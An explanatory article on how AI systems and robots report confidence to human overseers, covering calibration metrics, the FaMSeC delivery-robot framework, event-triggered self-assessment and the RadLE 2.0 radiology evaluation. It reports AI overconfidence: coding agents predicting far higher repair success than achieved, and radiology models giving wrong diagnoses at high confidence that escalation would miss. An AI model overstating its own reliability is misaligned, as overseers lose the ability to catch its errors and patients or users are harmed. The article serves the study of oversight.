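# Graded confidence signals from AI systems to their human overseers

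## What a confidence signal reports and how its accuracy is measured

A confidence signal is anything an AI system reports about how likely its own output or conduct is to be right. It can be a probability, a rating on a numbered scale, or a grade. A grade is one of a few levels, such as "high", "medium" and "low", each with its own meaning or action. The signal goes to an overseer, the person who supervises the system and can accept, check or stop what it does.

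An overseer often has to decide whether to accept an output without checking it, because checking everything takes time, and in some jobs it takes as long as doing the work by hand. Knowing only that the system is right 81% of the time does not help the overseer choose which outputs to check, because the same 81% applies to all of them. A confidence signal sorts the outputs, so the overseer can accept some and check others.

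Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ substantially in usefulness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which has confidence that tracks its correctness. An overseer can use that model's confidence to identify likely errors, but has no such signal from the other model. Developers of large models rarely publish the figures an overseer would need to tell the two apart. As an illustration rather than a full survey, the paper reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These documents contain dozens of test results but no measurement of whether the model's confidence tracks its correctness.

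### What the signal is about

An overseer can use a reading of "80%" only if they know what has an 80% chance of being true. In most research, the signal gives the chance that a single answer from the model is right. Researchers can also ask for the signal before the model answers. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the model then has to describe its own expected behaviour, without a finished answer to inspect.

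An agent, meaning a system that works through many steps with tools such as a file editor, can get most steps right and still fail the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test set whose tasks usually need changes to several files. Agents estimated the probability that a repair by another agent built on the same model would work. Those that had seen the finished repair were far too optimistic. With Gemini 3 Pro they predicted 77% success on average against an actual 22%, with GPT-5.2-Codex 73% against 35%, and with Claude Opus 4.5 61% against 27%. Agents that saw only the task description and the existing code distinguished future successes from failures slightly better than agents that also saw the repair. The difference for each model could be due to chance, but it went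 the same way in all three. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible-looking repair makes an agent more confident that it works.

A signal can also concern the system's conduct, meaning whether it followed its instructions. Suppose an overseer tells a coding agent to fix a fault without touching a certain file, and the agent edits the file and fixes the fault. Confidence in the result should be high, but confidence that the agent obeyed should be low. An agent can also follow every instruction and produce something that does not work. Testing a signal about conduct requires a record of what the system did, whereas an answer key is enough to test a signal about whether an answer is right.

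### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers obtain confidence from a language model in four ways.

**Token probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

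Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. This number works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) explains that in free text it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If somebody adds a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test, a sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each gets a lower probability even though the model has the same information as before.

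**Stated confidence** is the model's answer when an overseer or a program asks how likely its answer to a question is to be right. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, but many models nearly always give a high number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models of 3 to 9 billion parameters were given a plain request for a percentage, more than 90% of their ratings were near the maximum. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) suggested that models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Imitation cannot fully explain stated confidence, because the experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced it to an evaluation that the model computes while writing the answer, and this evaluation contains information that the token probabilities lack.

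**Answer agreement.** A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers agree. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. With free text, the program must first group answers that mean the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten samples per question and used a second model to compare them with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Agreement measures only how stable an answer is, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times gets a confidence of 1.0. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions looking for agreement between different models as one remedy, because they often make different errors.

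**A probe on activations** is a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right, using the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. To train one, researchers need access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that a trained probe takes a single pass through the model plus a simple calculation, while answer agreement would typically take 10 to 20 samples per question.

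### Calibration, on 1,000 answers

The same measures of accuracy apply whichever source the confidence comes from. They compare the confidence the system gave for each answer with whether the answer was right. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and grades its confidence in each answer as "high", "medium" or "low". Its developer has promised that 98% of "high" answers, 75% of "medium" answers and 25% of "low" answers will be right. Someone then checks whether each of the 1,000 answers is right.

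| Grade | Promised | Answers | Right | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 3 points |
| Medium | 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points |
| Low | 25% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 5 points |

Calibration is how closely a system's reported confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a group of outputs, so no single answer can show that "80%" was wrong. In the table, "high" and "medium" are slightly overconfident, meaning that outputs with those labels are right less often than the reported confidence implies, and "low" is slightly underconfident.

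Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the gaps into one number. It averages them, weighting each level by how many answers fall in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

$M$ is the number of levels, $n_m$ the number of answers at level $m$, $N$ the total, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of those answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ the confidence promised. For the 1,000 answers:

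$$0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.038$$

On average, then, a grade misstates the frequency of right answers by just under four percentage points.

Grades come with fixed levels, but for a continuous probability the analyst has to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and the result depends on the divisions. An analyst who put all 1,000 answers into one bin would compare an average confidence of 83.8% with an overall accuracy of 81% and get an ECE of 0.028, because the underconfidence of the "low" grade would now offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows with a two-case example that ECE can also jump when the predictions hardly change. Suppose a system is always right on one kind of question and always wrong on another, equally common kind. If it reports a confidence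 of 0.5 for every question, its ECE is zero. If it instead reports 0.501 for the questions it gets right and 0.499 for the others, which is if anything an improvement, its ECE calculated strictly, without bins, is about 0.5.

### Discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration leaves open how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a direct meaning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In symbols, with $s^{+}$ the confidence of a random right answer and $s^{-}$ that of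 a random wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

The second term gives half credit for ties, which matters for grades because many pairs tie when there are only three levels. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of AI systems for tuberculosis screening, follows the same convention.

The 1,000 answers contain 810 right and 190 wrong, which makes 810 × 190 = 153,900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Right answers graded "high" rank above the 160 wrong answers graded "medium" or "low" in 570 × 160 = 91,200 pairs. Right answers graded "medium" rank above the 70 wrong answers graded "low" in another 14,700. The two answers have the same grade in 38,100 pairs (17,100 "high", 18,900 "medium" and 2,100 "low"), and each of these ties counts as half. The total is 124,950, and dividing by 153,900 gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Its similarity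 to the system's accuracy of 81% is a coincidence.

AUROC depends only on the order of the grades. If the developer had promised 99.9%, 99% and 98% for the same three groups, AUROC would still be 0.81, but ECE would rise to 0.184. An overseer who believed those promises would accept 70 wrong answers out of 100 in the "low" group.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

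$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer graded "high" adds $(0.98-1)^2 = 0.0004$ to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9604, about 2,400 times as much. Over all 1,000 answers the score is 0.114. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score breaks down into calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ from the overall accuracy) and uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are). Here the uncertainty is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. Sorting the answers into three groups subtracts 0.041, and the errors in the stated probabilities add less than 0.002. Correcting those probabilities to 95%, 70% and 30% would bring ECE to zero but hardly change the Brier score, so any large improvement would have to come from better sorting.

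### A signal that always reads 81%

If the signal reads "81%" for every answer instead of using the three grades, ECE improves from 0.038 to zero, because exactly 81% of the answers are right. But the overseer learns nothing about any individual answer beyond the overall accuracy. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is tied, and the Brier score worsens from 0.114 to 0.154.

Suppose the overseer has time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers. With the three grades, the overseer can check every answer marked "medium" or "low" and find 160 of the 190 errors, leaving 30 among the 600 accepted. With the constant signal, the overseer can only pick 400 answers at random and finds 76 errors on average, leaving 114.

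Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, use a constant signal of this sort to argue that ECE alone is a poor guide to trust. They compare it with a signal that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. That signal has an ECE of 0.25, which looks very poor, but an overseer who accepts every answer rated above 0.5 would make no mistakes with it. An overseer who requires 0.9 would accept nothing. A signal's quality therefore depends partly on how much certainty the task needs, which neither ECE nor AUROC takes into account.

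Something close to the constant signal appears in real data. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT agents' estimates for finished repairs using Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from raw confidence to observed success. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, so anyone who saw only that measure would think the problem was solved. But the rescaling could not change the order of the estimates, and their AUROC stayed at 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance. This kind of miscalibration is easy to repair if marked answers are available to fit the curve and later cases resemble them, but improving poor discrimination requires a better source of confidence.

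It is hard to say which source of confidence is better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where the same models' stated confidence is near chance. Whether token probability or stated confidence does better can depend on how the experimenter measures them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions, kept the answers and the stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they read its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt under which the model had written it. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.70. A published AUROC for token probability therefore applies to only one way of reading it, and an overseer's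 own system may read it differently.

### Numbers or grades

Turning a probability into a grade discards information. Suppose the 600 "high" answers consist of 300 with a probability of 99% and 300 with a probability of 91%. An overseer who can tolerate at most one error in twenty answers would want to check the second group, but couldn't tell from the grade which answers belong to it.

The best measurements of this loss come from human forecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 forecasts of political events that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider bin and compared Brier scores. The average score got 2% worse with seven equal bins, 12% worse with three and 31% worse with two. Skilled forecasters lost far more. With three bins, the top 2% of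 performers had an average score 236% worse and a median score 55% worse, whereas untrained people working alone lost only 6% on average. Part of the reason is that a forecaster who says 99% and is right has almost no error, and rounding that forecast to 83% adds some. The use of midpoints doesn't explain the whole effect, because the findings held when Friedman and colleagues rounded to the average forecast within each bin instead.

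The placement of the levels also matters. The U.S. intelligence guidelines of 2015 use seven phrases that cover unequal ranges of probability, with narrow ranges at the two ends. Rounding to these levels worsened the top forecasters' accuracy scores by 6% on average, compared with 40% for seven equal bins. For an AI system that is right most of the time, the distinctions worth keeping are probably near the top of the scale, where equal bins blur them. The exact boundaries should depend on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take.

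Reducing a language model's stated confidence to a few grades loses less detail than a 0–100 scale suggests, because models mostly use only a few of the numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on that scale. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it answered "95". Such numbers are in effect already grades, and they are misleading when read as probabilities. An overseer would do better to treat "100" as a label and look up how often answers with that label are right.

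Asking the model for a fairly fine rating and converting it to a grade afterwards seems safer than asking for a grade directly. Dai and Wang compared several scales by measuring how well the ratings separated right from wrong answers, relative to the model's skill at the task, with 1 meaning no loss. The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model, and the scale from 0 to 5 did worst. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale, 0.92 on the usual 0 to 100 scale, and 0.84 on the 0 to 5 scale. The measure may be somewhat unfair to short scales because it counts a rating as confident only above 90% or 95% of the maximum, and on a scale from 0 to 5 only a 5 qualifies.

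Using a few grades loses detail but makes the signal's accuracy much easier for an overseer to verify. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly over 101 levels, each level holds about ten, too few to tell 95% accuracy from 80%. The 600 answers in "high" are enough to estimate that grade's accuracy to within about two percentage points, which establishes that the promised 98% was too high. Even with three grades, however, a grade can contain too few answers for a precise estimate. With 100 answers in "low", the observed 30% could easily be off by nine points, so the gap between 25% and 30% may be due to chance. A small set of grades also fits a small set of actions, such as accepting, checking and stopping, though whether people respond better to numbers or to grades is a separate question.

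A confidence grade needs a stated meaning to be useful. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. A bare "high" or "medium" from an AI system can be misread in the same way. "High: of the last 600 answers with this grade, 570 were right" is much harder to misread, and the overseer can test that figure against the next 600 answers.

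## A delivery robot that rates its own chance of success

A robot that plans with a model of its surroundings can produce a confidence signal by simulating the task many times before it sets off and comparing the results with what the overseer requires. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which splits the robot's confidence into separate factors, each with its own rating.

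The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the cargo if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give some indication of where the gang is. The truck can take time to gather that information, or hurry to its destination and risk an encounter. The overseer is a dispatcher who can approve or cancel the delivery before it starts but doesn't know how the truck's software works.

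The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step action under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- the states, here the positions of the truck and the gang;
- the actions, such as turning left, going back or staying put;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action;
- the rewards, here a loss of 100 points for each time step on the road, a loss of 1,000 if the gang catches the truck, and a gain of 1,000 for reaching the destination.

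"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history makes no difference. A program called a solver then looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, with the highest expected total reward:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An exact solver must evaluate every combination of state and action, which takes too long on a large network, so robots often use approximate solvers. One example is Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the current state and looks a limited number of steps ahead.

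### Five indicators, two of them computed

FaMSeC has five indicators, each of which checks a different part of this process.

| Indicator | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Will the likely results meet the evaluator's standard? |
| Solver quality | Is the policy about as good as a trusted solver would find? |
| Model quality | Do the model's predictions match what the robot observes? |
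| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the states and rewards describe what the user wants? |
| Past experience | How did earlier attempts at this task or similar ones go? |

Israelsen and colleagues fully compute only two of the indicators, outcome assessment and solver quality. Both take the model as given, so the robot can generate the data it needs by simulation. The other indicators concern the model itself or knowledge from outside it, so simulation inside the model can't provide the data they need.

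Statisticians can test model quality by comparing a model's predictions with records of real runs, but a truck making its first delivery on a new network has no such records. Alignment is even harder to assess. Existing methods can infer a person's preferences from their choices and compare them with the robot's rewards, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can tell whether the model includes everything the user cares about. An assessment of past experience should draw on other tasks and other robots. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to ambush trucks instead of chasing them. The truck's model would not include this change, but another company's truck may already have encountered it. Turning such knowledge into a rating remains an open problem.

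### From simulated runs to a label

Outcome assessment starts with the policy the solver found. The truck follows this policy through, say, 1,000 simulated deliveries, and a program adds up the rewards from each one. The totals form a spread of outcomes, some good and some bad.

An evaluator, who may be the overseer or a designer, sets a standard $z^*$, the lowest acceptable outcome. With the rewards above, a standard of zero requires the truck to reach its destination within ten time steps without being caught, because ten steps cost the 1,000 points that arrival earns. The program then calculates how far the runs exceed the standard on average, counting runs below it as zero, and how far they fall short on average, counting runs above it as zero:

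$$U = \mathbb{E}[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - z, 0)]$$

The letter $z$ stands for the outcome of a run. In its simplest setting, the score is

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. Suppose half the runs end at −5 and half at 25, and the standard is zero. Then $U$ is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, $L$ is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

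The last step turns the score into a grade. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used five labels: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" up to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. A score of 0.67 is therefore "good".

The solver already computes the robot's expected reward, but this can't replace a confidence rating because an average doesn't show how much the outcomes vary. The three sets of outcomes below have the same average, so a solver that maximises expected reward would rank them equally, whereas an overseer would probably prefer some to others.

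| Simulated outcomes | Average | Runs above zero | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | 10 | 100% | 1.00 | Very good |
| −5 or 25, equally often | 10 | 50% | 0.67 | Good |
| −80 or 100, equally often | 10 | 50% | 0.11 | Fair |

Expected reward also has no fixed scale. If a designer doubles every reward, the truck behaves the same way but its expected reward doubles, so an overseer can learn little from the figure alone. Expected reward also doesn't depend on what the overseer needs. Raising the standard from 0 to 10 lowers the score in the second row from 0.67 to 0, while the average reward stays at 10.

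The score reflects how much each run succeeds or fails by, as well as how often runs meet the standard, so it is not a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one. In the second row, a score of 0.67, labelled "good", goes with a 50% chance of meeting the standard. For tasks that either succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a variant that counts only how often runs meet the standard. If a share $p$ of runs meet it, the score is $2p - 1$. An evaluator can convert this score back into a probability and check it against real outcomes with the Brier score.

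The score also gives too little weight to rare disasters. Suppose 99% of runs gain 10 points and 1% lose 300. The score is 0.53, which is labeled "good", even if losing 300 points means losing the truck. Squaring each distance from the standard before averaging gives large losses more weight and lowers the score to −0.80, or "very bad". Israelsen and colleagues mention this option but prefer plain averages because non-specialists can interpret them more easily. An evaluator can also rate several outcomes separately, such as arriving on time and escaping the gang.

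### Hard roads and poor plans

Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of one typical delivery problem, using the best policy the model allowed. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was negative. Since the policy could not be improved, the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads. They also ran 1,000 simulations on each of three road networks. The score indicated no chance of success on a network where the truck could not avoid capture, improved on one with a few routes to the destination, and was much higher on one with several escape routes.

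A low score can also come from a poor policy. When Israelsen and colleagues used a policy from a solver that had not finished its calculations on the easiest of the three networks, every simulated run ended below zero and the score was −1. The score was a correct prediction for that policy. But a dispatcher who saw only the outcome rating might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the remedy was to give the solver more time.

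Solver quality separates the two cases by comparing the spread of rewards under the robot's policy with the spread a trusted solver would achieve using more time or computing power. The robot usually can't run the trusted solver on the road, so Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict that solver's results. The rating runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the robot's solver does as well as the trusted one.

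Which solvers do well depends on the task. On a network with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine steps ahead. On a network with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 steps ahead, but one that looked only one step ahead still scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers looking 4 to 19 steps ahead looked far enough to make the truck hesitate, so it lost points for loitering.

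An overseer needs to see both ratings, because the outcome rating may not describe the task accurately if solver quality is poor. A poor outcome rating is not itself a reason to doubt solver quality.

### What people did with the ratings

Israelsen and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 255 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants looked at maps of the doughnut problem and approved or cancelled each delivery. Their pay rose with successful deliveries, fell slightly when they cancelled, and fell sharply when the gang caught a truck they had approved. People who saw both the outcome and the solver ratings completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and they reported slightly more trust in the truck.

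Conlon and colleagues tested outcome ratings alone, on a task that gave people more choices. Their 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort. Most of the grid was dark until the robot came near. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Each task started with five points of bonus pay. A failure cost all five, an abort cost three, and each step the participant drove cost a tenth of a point, so people had a reason to let the robot drive when they thought it could reach the goal.

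For each layout, the robot ran 100 simulations and computed a rating, which appeared above the map as a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." Some participants got these informed reports, while others got random reports, for which a program picked one of the five labels at random. Everyone also completed some tasks with no report. Conlon and colleagues also varied how the robots drove, so that some followed their policy and others chose a random action about half the time.

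People failed fewer tasks with informed reports than with none, and a difference of that size would be very unlikely by chance. They also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, which probably explains part of the drop in failures. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. However, the test statistic and the 904 tasks they report imply a value of about 0.15, which researchers usually call small. Their test also compared informed reports only with no reports, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accurate ratings and how much from having any warning on the screen.

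The reports hardly changed people's stated trust in the robot. Participants rated its capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports, but both differences could be due to chance. Good driving raised the same ratings by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants based their trust ratings on the robot's driving and ignored the quality of its self-assessment.

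The clearest effect was on who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured it with a control proportion:

$$\frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

The symbols $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{person}}$ stand for the number of actions each took, so 1 means that the robot did all the driving and −1 that the person did. People did more of the driving when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. They tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate, so a wrong label can lead someone to rely on a robot that will fail or to take over from one that would have succeeded.

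### When a rating goes stale

In this trial the robot gave its rating before the task and never revised it. Such a rating is based on how the model represented the surroundings at the start. If debris falls across the road ten minutes later, the display still shows "good". Repeating the simulations continually would keep the rating current, but simulations can be slow. In Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, one reassessment took 46 seconds on average, because the program had to run a detailed simulator ten times.

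Their solution is Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment. "Generalized" means that it can rate any outcome that an evaluator can rank from worse to better, such as arriving within 60 seconds, and "event-triggered" means that it repeats the simulations only when something unexpected happens. Before the task, the robot simulates the run, reports a first rating and stores the predicted positions for each moment. During the task, a quick check compares each observed position with the stored prediction, using a measure called the surprise index:

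$$\mathrm{SI}(e) = \sum_{x:\, \pi(x) < \pi(e)} \pi(x)$$

Here $e$ is the observation and $\pi$ the predicted distribution. The index is the total probability of all outcomes with a lower predicted probability than the observed one. For a continuous quantity such as position, the sum becomes an integral. The index is near 1 for an ordinary observation and near 0 for a very surprising one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is about 0.62 if the robot is observed at 10.5 metres and just under 0.05 if it is observed at 8 metres.

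When the robot monitors several quantities, the check uses the lowest of their indices. If that index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, stores the new predictions and reports a new rating. Otherwise it carries on. The check takes about three milliseconds.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) had earlier tested in simulation whether updated ratings lead to better decisions. A robot chose among three delivery points according to its own ratings, with 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, rating once at the start worked as well as updating, and both led to more deliveries than choosing at random. When the obstacles moved after ten time steps, updating led to more deliveries than either alternative. The updated ratings fell when obstacles appeared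 on an easy course and rose when obstacles were removed from a hard one.

The threshold determines how often the robot reassesses itself. The 2024 experiments tested seven values on a simulated course with a patch of difficult ground and then a wall, neither of which was in the model at the start. Higher thresholds led to more reassessments, more computing time and more accurate ratings. The benchmark for accuracy was a rating by the same method at every time step. The occasional ratings stayed close to these continual ones, but the result doesn't show whether either matched the robot's real success rate.

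A demonstration on a real wheeled robot showed how an overseer could use the updates. Partway through each of ten runs, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, and the gap between its actual and predicted positions grew until the check triggered a reassessment. The display then changed to "very bad confidence". The overseer drove the robot around the box and handed back control, the rating rose to "very good", and the robot reached its goal. The demonstration showed that the system works as designed, but because the paper's first author played the overseer, it can't show whether other people would make better decisions with it.

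### What the robot's model leaves out

All of these ratings depend on the robot's model. If the model contains no ambushes, the simulated truck never drives into one, and the outcome score can be high on a road where the real truck would be caught. The human trial may have had a similar problem on a small scale. Conlon and colleagues describe the robot as computing its ratings by simulating its normal policy, even though some participants had a robot that took random actions half the time. If so, even the informed reports overstated that robot's chance of success.

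The surprise check catches some errors of this kind, but only in the quantities that a designer has chosen to monitor, and it can't repair the model. In the demonstration, the rating fell to "very bad" because the robot's camera recognised the box and a program added a matching obstacle to the simulation. If the camera had missed the box, the robot's failure to move would still have triggered a reassessment. But the simulated robot would have driven through the place where the box stood, and the new rating could well have been high again.

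The experiments made recognition easy. Printed tags identified the box, and a camera system in the laboratory gave the robot its exact position. In the 2023 simulation, the robot's model used the same rules of movement as the environment, so the model could be wrong only about where the obstacles were. Outside a laboratory, the robot would have to tell a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, and the outcome rating does not account for mistakes in doing so.

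Some robots have no model to simulate with. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, can produce a policy that chooses an action directly from the current situation, without predicting what will happen next. The two computed indicators from Israelsen and colleagues rely on full predictions of outcomes, which they acknowledge are much harder to obtain for such systems.

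## Letting a model's stated confidence decide which cases a human sees

A chatbot that reads X-rays has no road network to simulate, and an agent that repairs software usually has nothing comparable, so their developers often use a simpler signal. They ask the model how sure it is and pass the case to a human, a step known as escalation, when the reported confidence is low. This rule needs no marked answers or extra training. It is useful only if low confidence picks out most of the errors without also picking out more correct answers than the overseer has time to check.

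Two evaluations have tested how well this works for models not specially trained to rate themselves. One is RadLE 2.0 (2026), a radiology test. The other is a small study of 2,004 decisions in mathematics, general knowledge and software repair.

### Sixteen models on 200 radiology cases

RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam") comes from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 83% for board-certified radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5, until then the best model. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The lab had chosen cases that radiologists struggle with, so these figures don't describe performance on routine scans.

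Version 2.0 adds confidence ratings. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". The lab then ranked the models on three indices, and a different model led each one.

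| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted | Accuracy combined with the confidence of each answer | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy | Share of all 200 cases diagnosed correctly | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover readiness | Reliability of the answers a model gives alone, how many cases it handles alone, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

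On the main measure, the confidence-weighted index, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best model scored 758. The strongest models came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so how the models used the confidence scale probably accounts for much of the gap on the index.

The handover index is the closest of the three to the escalation rule. It has to include the number of cases a model handles alone, because a system that handed every case to a human would never give a wrong diagnosis but would save nobody any work. Muse Spark 1.1's lead fits with an earlier change. Meta had nearly halved the rate at which the model makes things up, and most of the drop came from the model declining to answer more often.

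Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses at high confidence. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the models trained for medicine did worse. They gave a diagnosis in nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. If a hospital used one of these models and sent radiologists only the cases the model reported being unsure about, most of the model's errors would never reach a radiologist.

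### What the radiology scoring rewards

A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns zero. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, full points must be 10 per case. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for a highly confident answer is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is above zero whenever $p$ is above 50%, so guessing then raises the expected score. A test that counts only accuracy is more lenient, since a guess can never lower the score.

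A threshold of 50% is still low for a diagnosis that nobody will check. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 cases. If it answers them all at the highest confidence, it will on average gain a total of 100 points and make 20 confident misdiagnoses. If it passes all 50 to a radiologist, it gains nothing. If a hospital considered a wrong diagnosis nine times as bad as a right one is good, it would want the model to answer alone only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

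The total score also doesn't show how many confident errors a model made. A score of about 760 could come from 138 right and 62 wrong answers, all at the highest confidence, or from 100 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 76 cases of "I don't know". The second system would be much safer to leave unsupervised.

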